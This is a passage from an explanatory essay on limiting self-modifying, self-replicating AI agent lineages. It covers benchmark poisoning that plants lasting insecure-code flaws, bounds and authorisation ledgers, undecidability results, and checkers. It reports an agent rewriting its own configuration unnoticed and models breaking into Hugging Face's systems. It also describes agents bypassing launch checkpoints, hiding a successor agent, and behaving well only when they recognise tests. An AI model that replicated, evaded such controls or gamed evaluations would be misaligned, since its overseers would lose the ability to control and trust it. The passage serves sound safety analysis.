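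The equation is also more useful for explaining the objection than for forecasting. It assumes that G stays roughly constant, but a language model can rewrite a large part of an agent in one step and change which traits vary together.

### Flaws that clean tests do not remove

Breeders also depend on the quality of their tests. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to alter a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, so that it would keep reinserting a hidden flaw even when someone rebuilt it from clean source code. Roesner and Kohno investigated whether something similar could happen to self-modifying agents if an attacker controlled the benchmark but had no access to the agents or their models.

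Researchers tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. In each, a corrupted benchmark could lead to agents that wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks that did not call for it. The attack did not work with every model or every kind of flaw. It succeeded on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after the researchers changed an internal instruction that favoured general improvements over task-specific ones. The original instruction was therefore a useful safeguard, although its designers probably did not intend it as a security measure.

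The flaws were also hard to remove. They remained when Roesner and Kohno let the affected agents continue evolving on clean tests, and also after further evolution on a more general security benchmark. Tests designed with knowledge of the flaw did better, but removed it completely from only one of the three systems. The breeder's equation suggests why clean tests fail. If agents with the flaw score as well as those without it, there is no direct selection against the flaw, and it disappears only by chance or as a side effect of another change.

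Automated reviewers did not reliably help either. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee of language-model reviewers approved the harmful changes. An added security reviewer approved one such change, then required a safer version in the next generation.

The experiments used few runs and small benchmarks in which every task was corrupted, so they do not show how well hiding a few bad tasks in a large benchmark would work. However, the results indicate that returning to good tests may not undo the effects of bad ones. An archive is a better remedy because breeders can restart from a version that predates the flaw, provided they notice it and know when it appeared.

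### Novelty and control

Researchers who study open-ended systems, which keep producing new things without a fixed goal, have long recognised a tension between creativity and control. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes the designer's indirect influence over what such systems produce as one of the larger safety challenges. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, develops this into a broader argument.

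They call a system open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer, but the observer can learn to predict them better by seeing more of them. An observer who stops learning will therefore always meet less predictable products later. If the coding agent's lineage is open-ended, a safety assessment of this Friday's version becomes a poorer guide to later versions over time, so the team has to keep reassessing its agents.

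Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They point to OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its community built a registry of over 5,400 skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This illustrates development outpacing security, but it does not establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. In the breeder's equation, the sacrifice needed to keep agents controllable ranges from slight to severe, depending on the covariance and on how well breeders can measure control.

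The remedies that Sheth and colleagues suggest include setting budgets for how much, or how quickly, successive products may change, and keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know is safe. Both would limit the evolvability of agents that produce their own successors.

Sceptics might object that such limits would either fail or be so restrictive that they destroy the benefits. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want to constrain development broadly, and that studying risks early can prevent excessive regulation later. This addresses the concern about restrictiveness but leaves open whether the limits could work.

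### The limits that breeding needs

Control of selection cannot fully replace a limit on evolvability, because it works only if agents cannot evolve the ability to change the selection process. The Darwin Gödel Machine remained a breeding programme because its agents could not change the archive or how parents were chosen. Zhang and colleagues leave letting agents modify this process to future work. If agents gained that power, people would no longer fully control which ones reproduced, even if every agent stayed inside the sandbox.

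Breeders also need to examine versions before too many changes build up. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks, so the agent could have gone through about 14 rounds of change without human selection. The coding agent's company could prevent this by making new instructions and tools take effect only after the Friday review.

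These limits restrict improvement much less than a freeze does. The Darwin Gödel Machine made all its gains under fixed rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, and a weekly review would slow the coding agent's improvement without ending it. For agents that stay on machines people control, fixed selection rules, regular reviews and an archive of earlier versions are probably a better tradeoff than a ban on inherited change.

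However, this approach does not achieve the original proposal's aim. Breeders who select weak agents for programming ability will probably also bring them closer to being able to build new agents. The breeders would have to test every version for that ability and stop any line that came too close, which again limits how far the lineage can evolve. If an agent already has the ability, Friday's choice may come too late, because the agent could set up a copy elsewhere during the week.

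## How a limit could be written down

A breeder who wants to stop any line that comes close to building new agents has to define what counts as close. The rule needs to specify which system it covers, what quantity it bounds, how many generations the bound holds for, and what to do if the bound is breached.

For the coding agent, a company might write:

*The limit covers every agent that runs on the company's credentials, together with its prompt, notes, tools and scripts and any model it calls. Over the next 50 versions, and at most 500 agents in all, the chance that any of them becomes able to set up a working successor on an outside machine without an informed human decision must stay below one in a thousand. If a version does this in a test, the launch service stops the whole lineage and the provider cancels its keys.*

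Leaving out any part would leave a gap in the limit. If it covered only the language model, the lineage could still change through its notes and tools. If it set no maximum number of agents or generations, it would soon become meaningless, because small risks add up as a lineage grows. And if a breach led only to an investigation, the agents could keep reproducing during the investigation.

### Ability, authority and outcome

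A bound on ability means the agent cannot do a certain thing. A bound on authority means it lacks permission to do it, and a checkpoint stops it if it tries. A bound on outcome means no more than a set number of descendants may exist, however they arose.

Suppose the company adopts one bound of each kind. Under the ability bound, the coding agent must be unable to install a working copy of itself on an outside machine. Under the permission bound, it may start at most three agents per job, and the launch service refuses a fourth. Under the outcome bound, it may never have more than 20 descendants. A weak agent fails every installation test and never asks for a fourth agent on a job. But if it starts three agents on each of seven jobs, it has 21 descendants and breaches only the outcome bound. Now suppose the company starts over with a stronger model and closes the launch service. The new agent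 installs a working copy of itself during the test, which breaches the ability bound. It still respects the other two bounds, because it has no permission to start agents and has no descendants.

The bounds also fail in different circumstances. If an agent escapes, the launch service can no longer refuse its requests and nobody can reliably count its descendants, but a bound on its ability still holds. An ability bound can fail, however, as soon as someone connects the agent to a better model. It is also harder to check, because an agent may fail a test on purpose or for lack of a good scaffold.

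None of the three bounds limits evolvability if it applies only to today's agent. An ability bound limits it when it covers every version the lineage could reach, as in the company's draft. An authority bound can help by preventing certain changes from taking effect, and an outcome bound can help by reducing the number of variants. Agents on strong models already breach the ability bound, so only the other two are left.

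### An evolvability risk assessment

Rana and Singh want regulators to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing practice. Current frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act, concentrate on matters like intended use, capability, transparency and human oversight. In Rana and Singh's view, these frameworks do not identify when a fairly static system turns into a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. Their assessment would examine five properties:

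1. Replication: can the system create new instances on its own?
2. Inheritance: do prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist?
3. Variation: can the system rewrite, fine-tune or merge its parts, or make new tools?
4. Selection: do rewards, benchmarks, users, markets, survival or the evasion of controls favour some variants?
5. Access: can the system use browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or an institution's workflows?

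An assessor could check four of these fairly easily for the coding agent. They could find new instances in launch records, identify inheritance and variation by comparing successive versions, and determine the agent's access from a list of its credentials and network permissions. Selection is harder to assess since nearly every commercial product undergoes it, if only because companies keep the versions that customers like. Many ordinary coding agents would therefore have at least four of the five properties. Rana and Singh offer no scale for the properties and no rule for combining them, so two assessors could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether the agent needs a limit.

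They also propose six conditions for release. Agents must not acquire cloud resources autonomously or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers must sign every variant and be able to revoke it, run agents in sandboxes, and keep independent logs of high-risk tool calls. Agents must also pass shutdown tests, chosen in advance, that check whether they still accept correction in unfamiliar situations.

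Signatures and logs are the easiest of these to audit, once someone has decided which files a signature covers and which calls count as high-risk. Invoices show what an agent rented through the company's account, but not what it rented through an account of its own. "Unsupervised" needs a definition that makes clear whether an agent is supervised when a person approves two hundred of its requests a day without reading them. Auditors can easily check that a sandbox exists, but it is hard to judge how good it is. The shutdown tests are the least measurable, because testers cannot try every unfamiliar condition.

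Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but none contains a number. Most restrict authority, and a company could meet all six while breeding ten thousand versions of its agent. The conditions would usefully make a lineage easier to trace and stop, but they would not keep its evolvability below any stated level.

### Dividing authority among successors

A rule that looks safe for each successor can fail for the whole lineage. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may make certain payments, spend up to 100 units and occupy one slot on a production system. It produces two successors with harmless changes, and each passes inspection. If each inherits the parent's permissions, the pair can spend 200 units and occupy two slots. The successors might also combine permissions that are safe separately. If one may read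 confidential data and the other may send data to outside addresses, together they can leak the data, although nobody authorised that.

Under Zhu and Wang's proposal, a lineage can divide or use up its authority but cannot multiply it. A ledger outside the agents' control records every generation. Each record includes a fingerprint of the agent's code and configuration, its one parent, and a unique serial number. A checkpoint called a broker consults the ledger before a protected action such as a payment. A new version has no authority until a certifier independent of its proposer approves it.

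When an agent forks, the ledger retires the parent and activates the children in a single step, so a crash cannot leave parent and children able to spend the same money. The children's budgets may add up to no more than the parent had left. At every moment, the lineage therefore satisfies

c + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

where c is everything the lineage has spent, each b is what one live agent may still spend, and B is the original grant.

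Suppose the parent spends 30 of its 100 units and then forks into two children with budgets of 40 and 30. The first child spends 10 and forks into two agents with 15 each. The lineage has now spent 40 units, and its three live agents have 15, 15 and 30 left. The spent and remaining units still total 100, because forking only divides the remaining budget.

Some permissions cannot be divided this way. In Zhu and Wang's implementation, only one live agent at a time may hold each kind of permission, so only one of the children would get the production slot. To prevent the leak, the broker has to check the complete action, including where the data came from and where it is going, against a single agent's grant, so that two cooperating agents are not allowed to do together what neither may do alone.

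Revoking an agent also blocks its descendants. Every agent's record lists all its ancestors, and the ledger permanently lists the agents that people have revoked. The broker refuses any agent that has a revoked ancestor. Even a descendant that has been offline for a month will fail at its first protected request, so nobody has to find it beforehand.

Restoring an old version does not restore its old budget either. Suppose the company finds a fault in the child that has 30 units left and replaces it with the original program, which once had 100. The ledger records the restored program as a new generation with a budget of at most 30 units. Without this rule, each such repair could renew the lineage's budget.

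Zhu and Wang ran 32 test cases through each of two interfaces, and the program made the intended decision all 64 times. A separate checker accepted the records of those decisions and rejected all 28 records that the researchers had falsified. They also connected the scheme to one modified tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. These tests show that the program follows its rules in the chosen cases, but they don't show that it would stop a capable agent from getting round it. The prototype does not verify who is making a request. The formal guarantees also depend on several assumptions, including that every protected action passes through a broker that agents cannot alter or avoid (complete mediation).

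The scheme limits how much a lineage can spend and which permissions its agents hold at the same time, but it leaves them free to become more capable. Better successors could replace an agent ten thousand times without the lineage exceeding its budget or occupying a second slot. The scheme therefore restricts what an evolved agent can do through the company's own systems, but does not make the lineage less evolvable.

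A company could probably adapt the scheme by counting each new generation against a separate budget of births. Forking or restoring agents would then not replenish the supply of variants. People still could, because Zhu and Wang let an independent authority issue a new grant once the old agents are inactive. A permanent ceiling limits how much the agents hold at one time, but the count of their lifetime use restarts at zero with each new grant. Ten successive grants of 100 units would let the agents use 1,000 units in total.

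### Developers' thresholds for AI research

The leading developers' safety frameworks rely mainly on bounds on ability. Their relevant thresholds concern AI that does AI research. Such research includes training new models, which is the most difficult way for an agent to build another agent. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An AI meets the threshold in a row if it reaches either the ability or the pace listed there.

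| Developer | Ability | Pace of progress | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five | Capabilities advance at twice the expected rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research | Stronger security research, complete logs of AI development, alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review |
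| OpenAI | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | Models could do the work of any of its teams that improve AI, at about the same cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Tighter security, and a safety case before external or high-risk internal use |

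OpenAI also has a lower level, which a model reaches when it has the same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI requires stronger security but not a halt.

In Anthropic's example of a doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, while a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's fivefold standard would trigger a halt much later, after about three years' worth of progress. The arithmetic is roughly right for the pace criterion, since six months at five times the 2024 rate amounts to two and a half years of progress, but the superhuman agent could trigger the halt sooner. The two companies also use different baselines. If progress without AI's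 help were now twice as fast as in 2024, OpenAI's standard would be 2.5 times the current unaided rate, not far from Anthropic's doubling.

The essay is more persuasive on measurement. OpenAI has not defined "several months" or explained how to compare one generational improvement with another. The essay also criticises an earlier model's safety report because self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same weakness. Outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber abilities, but the self-improvement section contains only OpenAI's own evaluations. In one of these, Astra found 32 of 41 real bugs (78.05 per cent) that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI places this score below its indicative threshold for the lower level. Outsiders cannot tell from the score how far Astra is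 from the threshold itself, which concerns the model's effect on a whole company.

The essay proposes a halt when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two months. This rule is much clearer, though assessors would need a good supply of two-month tasks.

More recently, OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would be even less suitable for an evolving agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, made its gains with a frozen model, whose perplexity could not have changed.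 Google's evaluations would suit a lineage of agents better, because they try to use the scaffolds that people are likely to build around a model. But Google looks for material changes in capability after training runs, so it might miss a change that an agent makes to its own scaffold between them.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Events in 2026 tested OpenAI's halt rule for cyberattacks rather than self-improvement. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Nolan (2026) reported that outside experts thought the models might have crossed one of OpenAI's red lines. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. The company's framework calls for a halt at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

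OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and isolated its research systems more strictly. It also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the determination. The threshold affected development, but it set a condition for continuing rather than a limit on the model's ability. OpenAI itself decided when the model had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were sufficient.

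Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic moved away from that commitment and began to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones to set the pace. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July. Frequent revision is reasonable while knowledge is changing fast, but a written limit needs to specify who may change it, or a company could respond to a breach by moving the threshold.

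### Autonomous replication in the frameworks

OpenAI's earlier framework covered self-replication under "Model Autonomy", a category with formal thresholds. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI kept thresholds for self-improvement but moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a list of research topics, because it did not consider the threat models mature enough. This research category covers a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, to the point of causing severe harm. It excludes cases that depend on abilities in other tracked categories, so an agent that spread by breaking into computers, as in Palisade's experiment, might count as a cyber risk instead.

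*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, objected that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is doomed, above all for autonomous replication. The worm and self-copying experiments have since strengthened this objection by providing both a detailed threat and a way to measure it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes in its highest level for loss of control the example of a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except those for self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The rewrite is an opportunity to restore a threshold for replication.

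Google DeepMind (2024) included autonomy among the risk areas of its first framework. The April 2026 version has no separate level for autonomy. The nearest equivalent is a level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The framework also mentions that security measures protect against a model copying itself out.

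An earlier Anthropic policy used the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint on the way to automated research. It noted that this checkpoint might also be relevant to replication. Writing a limit this way is useful because a simpler test can give warning before an agent gains the dangerous ability. Version 3.4 of the policy lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but has no separate threshold for replication.

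None of the three frameworks therefore sets a separate, firm threshold for the ability that matters most to the argument's first premise. A developer could write one from the existing experiments, specifying how often an agent may succeed in setting up a successor on an unfamiliar machine, whether that successor can do the same, and whether it passes on changes. Several current models would probably exceed any strict threshold on poorly protected machines, so the developer would also have to decide immediately how to respond.

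## What can be proved about a limit and what can only be tested

After writing down a limit, a developer still has to find out whether an agent keeps to it. A proof would be ideal because it could cover every situation the agent might meet and every successor it might have, whereas tests cover only the situations someone tries. The theory of computation restricts what anyone can prove about programs, but less than people often suppose.

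### Rice's theorem and Cohen's virus

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no procedure can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. A procedure decides a question if it always finishes with the right answer, and a question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the digit 7, which anyone can settle by reading it. "Will this program ever launch another agent?" is a non-trivial question about behaviour, so no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

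The computer scientist Fred Cohen gave a direct argument for self-copying programs. He used the word virus for a program that infects other programs by putting a copy of itself, possibly a changed one, into them. The argument in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, goes as follows:

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D, which reads any program and correctly reports whether it is a virus.
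2. Write a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own text. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can have its own text available.
3. If D reports that CV is a virus, CV stops. If D reports that it is not, CV infects another program.
4. In the first case CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus. In the second case it is one. D is wrong both times.

A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. The same argument applies to launching agents, because the coding agent could write a script that runs the company's checker on itself and launches an agent only if the script passes.

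Cohen also considered viruses that evolve, including one that inserts random, useless statements into each copy so that no two copies look alike. A company that approves one version of a program also cannot always verify that later versions behave identically, because no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. Suppose that two versions, P1 and P2, each run an equivalence checker on the pair. If the checker returns "equivalent", P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they behave differently. If it returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically.

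Watching what programs do instead of reading them is also difficult, because legitimate work can involve the same actions as replication. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is doing its job, but it is a virus by Cohen's definition. Similarly, the coding agent starts processes to run its tests, just as it would to launch another agent.

### The extension to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to machines far more intelligent than people. They started from the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. For any program T and input I, someone could build a larger program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The larger program harms people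 only if T stops. A perfect detector of harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program and that the world could supply any input. They conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, disputes the assumption about simulation. It argues that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. This argument is good for a household controller but weaker for the coding agent, which has to run whatever code its job requires.

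The definition of containment is also strict. Alfonseca and colleagues require a strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. The contradiction disappears if people are willing to stop some harmless actions too. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that may be tiny but never zero. The kind of error matters a great deal for containment, and a checker can be built that rejects some harmless programs but never approves a harmful one.

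### Checkers that reject what they cannot clear

These theorems concern arbitrary programs, but a developer wants to know about a particular one. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, points out that a real computer has finitely many states, so in theory one could simulate a program until it stopped or repeated a state. This is impractical, because even a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with 39,457 digits.

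A cautious checker, which approves a program only if it can show that the program is safe, is much more useful. If it rejects Cohen's CV, CV does nothing, so the checker has rejected a harmless program. This is not a contradiction, because the checker isn't expected to approve every harmless program. A checker that rejects everything never approves a dangerous program, so cautious checkers should be judged by how many useful programs they can approve.

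Linux has a checker of this kind. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, once a verifier has approved them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier first rules out loops, then follows every possible path through the program and simulates each instruction. Versions of Linux before 5.3 rejected any program that contained a loop, according to eBPF Docs, so compilers had to write out the repeated steps in full. The verifier now accepts loops if it can establish that they end, but it has to check every permutation of them.

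### A language in which questions have answers

Restricting the language makes the checker's work easier. Suppose that a household controller runs programs like this one:

```
repeat 3:
    if dark: light on
    wait 10
light off
```

The language has commands to switch the light on or off, wait a stated number of minutes, test whether it is dark, and repeat a block a stated number of times. It has no variables and no command for running other programs. A checker can work out that this program takes 30 minutes, plus the moments needed to switch the light. The three tests for darkness give 2³ = 8 possible paths, and the checker can confirm that the light is off at the end of each. It can also confirm that no program in the language launches an agent, because no command does so.

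In exchange, the controller cannot count how often the light came on or wait indefinitely for a door to open. Checking can also require a lot of computation. With 40 repetitions instead of three, the program has about 1.1 trillion paths, although a well-designed checker could group most of them together.

Some questions about programs remain undecidable even when every program is guaranteed to finish. Suppose the designers add variables that can hold numbers of any size, and let a program repeat a block as many times as a variable specifies when the block begins. Every program still finishes. But a program could now read a number n, simulate a program written in an unrestricted language for n steps, and switch on the light only if the simulated program had stopped by then. Deciding whether any n would switch on the light would require solving the halting problem. The designers therefore have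 to choose the language's restrictions to suit the question the checker must answer.

The coding agent could not do its job in either language. But it could write Python inside a sandbox and use a small language of fixed requests, such as "install this approved library", for anything outside it.

### Proof by reachability

A checker can also prove some things about programs in ordinary languages if it ignores the conditions that decide which branch runs. It lists every function and the functions each one calls. It then follows every call from the places where instructions or outside data enter, until it finds no new functions. If it never reaches the function that launches agents, no sequence of the listed calls leads from those places to that function.

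Suppose the coding agent's log-summarising function calls a function that saves a note, and the agent's test runner calls one that can start any process, including another agent. The checker clears the log function but rejects the test runner, even if the test runner has only ever started tests. It also rejects Cohen's CV, whatever D reports, because CV's code contains a call to the infecting routine.

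Takashita built such a checker for a share-trading application with an AI component that must never place orders. The existing safeguard searched one file for a list of forbidden names. The list included "place_order", which appeared nowhere in the application, but omitted the functions that placed and sold orders. Takashita's replacement uses a map that lists the dangerous functions and the parts of the program that may reach them. The check also fails if the code writes to a destination missing from the map.

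Takashita then planted eight holes in a copy of the application. They included a forbidden call under another name, a call through a helper function, and a direct write to the file that records trades. The reachability check caught all eight, while the text search caught only the two in which a forbidden name appeared verbatim in the file it read.

This is good evidence against lists of forbidden words, but weaker evidence that the new checker is complete. Takashita wrote the application and the checker and chose the holes. Even if the holes had been a random sample, catching eight out of eight would be compatible with a checker that misses three in ten. When Takashita applied the checker to a note-taking program, it reported only three of the eleven entry points that could reach something dangerous, because it did not follow one type of internal message and did not recognise an alternative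 spelling of a module's name. A reachability proof can fail in this way whenever its list of paths is incomplete. After repairs, the checker found all eleven entry points and caught two further planted holes.

That list must also include paths that exist only some of the time. Suppose computer A is linked to B and C to D in even hours, and A to C and B to D in odd hours. An inspector who looks during an even hour finds no link from A or B to C or D, yet a program can move from A to B and then, an hour later, to D. In Takashita's simulation of 16,384 computers with links that rotate in this way, the two halves have no active link between them 93 per cent of the time, but separating them permanently means blocking 8,192 links. The effect was far smaller in records of the real Internet, where two years of rewiring at most doubled the number of links to block.

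A command line gives language-model agents many more ways to produce an effect. Because of it, five of the ten kinds of effect in Takashita's tool inventory remained possible after the other tools meant for them were removed. Only 43 of that agent's 143 tools were visible when the session began, but those 43 already covered all ten kinds. Six of the ten could outlast a reset of the agent's working memory, including changes to a code repository and tasks scheduled for later, and removing the network tools would have prevented none of these six. A proof that the agent cannot launch another agent during a session would therefore not rule out a scheduled task that launches one overnight.

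### Complete mediation and the register of descendants

A company does not need to predict what an agent will do if it controls the point where the agent's decisions take effect. If every request to start an agent goes through one launch service, and that service never starts more than three per job, then no version of the coding agent can start a fourth. To know this, the company only has to verify the launch service, a short program that does not evolve. Researchers have verified much larger programs, and CSER cites an operating system as an example.

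The argument relies on complete mediation, which means the agent must have no way to alter or avoid the launch service. Zhu and Wang, whose scheme lets a lineage divide its authority but not multiply it, make this their first assumption. They allow for a very hostile agent that controls its own code and memory, forks repeatedly, keeps old credentials and can crash the system that coordinates its replacement. But a single route around the launch service would void the guarantee. Suppose the coding agent has spent 40 of its 100 units when it finds a customer's card number in a file and pays for a server directly. The company's ledger still correctly records 40 units spent and 60 remaining, so it doesn't reveal the extra payment.

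The guarantees also require a full register of descendants. The register must record each descendant's parent before the descendant starts, and must keep that record even while the descendant is offline. Suppose the coding agent writes a "log cleaner" that is really another agent, and a colleague registers it as an unrelated program, so it receives its own budget. If the company later revokes the coding agent and all its descendants, the log cleaner keeps working because its record shows no revoked ancestor. Complete mediation does not prevent this, because every request went through the checkpoint, which applied the rules correctly to a false record.

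A checkpoint must also recognise the action it controls. Recognising a request to start a process is easy, but whether the process is an agent depends on what its code will do, which, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behaviour monitor could not be perfect, but considers it hard to define harmful behaviour precisely without also blocking useful programs. The company would do better to put the checkpoint at something every language-model agent needs, such as access to a model. A process without that access cannot act as such an agent, whatever its code contains, unless it can fit a small model into its sandbox.

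With complete mediation, the company can prove bounds on an agent's authority. If it also has a full register, it can prove a bound on how many descendants use its systems. It cannot prove in this way that an agent is unable to copy itself elsewhere, because that depends on how the agent would behave on computers without a checkpoint. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to derive such a guarantee from them.

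### How much a clean test record is worth

The company therefore has to test for ability, and rare failures need a very large number of tests. If an agent fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that it passes 3,000 trials. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

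(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The tests are thus compatible with a failure rate of about one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot show that. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below one in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

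These numbers are a serious problem for the company's draft limit for its coding agent. The one-in-a-thousand bound applies to a whole lineage of up to 500 agents, so each trial has to run an entire lineage. A direct test would need about 3,000 lineages without a failure, or up to 1.5 million agents.

Testing each step of replication separately takes fewer trials than testing the whole process. If an agent completes each of four steps in 5 per cent of trials, and the steps are independent, it completes all four about once in 160,000 attempts. A few hundred trials per step would give a rough estimate of that rate. But the steps are probably not independent, because an agent that is good at one may be good at the others. The true rate could therefore be much higher.

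The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The viruses in Cohen's examples do damage only when a trigger occurs. If the trigger is a particular 64-bit number, millions of ordinary trials would almost certainly miss it, but someone who knew the number could set off the virus at will.

### Agents that change, and agents that recognise tests

A test result applies only to the version tested. If the company runs 60 trials on each of 50 weekly versions and sees no failures, it has 3,000 clean trials, but the bound of one in 1,000 applies only to the average failure rate across those versions. The latest version has passed just 60 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost 5 per cent. The company could rely on the older results if it knew that the new version behaved like its predecessors, but Cohen's equivalence argument rules out any general procedure for confirming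 that. The company can reduce the problem by restricting what may change between full tests, for instance by allowing new notes but not new tools, although new notes can still change an agent's behaviour considerably.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers report in system cards, which describe the safety of new models, that recent models increasingly recognise evaluations. This makes a model's test results harder to interpret, though it does not necessarily make the model behave better.

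Suppose an agent launches another agent without authorisation in one of every 100 real jobs. It recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, but treats the rest as real jobs. Its failure rate in testing is then one in 10,000, and it has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it passed, the company would conclude that the failure rate was at most about one in 1,000, when the rate in real jobs was one in 100. Running more of the same tests would not correct this error, because it would only measure the agent's behaviour in tests more precisely.

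An agent does not need to be intelligent to behave differently during tests. Ofria's digital organisms, for example, evolved to stop replicating in a test environment. If a company removes every version that fails its tests, it favours versions that are safe, but also versions that behave safely only during tests. Müller and colleagues point out that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training.

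Realistic tests help because they give an agent fewer signs that it is being tested. The company can also gather evidence from real jobs. If the launch service records every request, the company can see what each version tries to do, and the service can refuse dangerous requests. This works only for actions that pass through the service, so if an agent found a way around it, the record would show nothing wrong.

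## Who would have to obey the limit, and what could make them

A company that can write down a limit and test for it still controls only its own agents. The fifth premise is that someone can enforce the limit on everyone able to run such agents: a laboratory running its own agents, competing laboratories, anyone who downloads an open-weight model, and people who release agents on purpose.

The argument that the limit could not be enforced has four steps. People will want evolvable agents because they are more useful than limited ones. Copying software costs almost nothing, so those who want them can get them. One person who ignores the limit is enough to start an uncontrolled lineage, and nobody can undo a release.

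### Existing and proposed rules

The rule closest to the original proposal comes from scientists who have no power to impose it. In March 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other researchers from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They applied this to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI could not avoid the rule by building a successor. They did not settle whether a single approval can cover many changes, such as the 80 rounds of self-modification that follow when a researcher starts the Darwin Gödel Machine.

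China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists self-replication among the ways AI might one day escape control. The framework is guidance and does not ban self-replication.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it mentions models "making copies of themselves" only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties. Its articles require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Providers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code lists self-replication and self-improvement as possible sources of loss of control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

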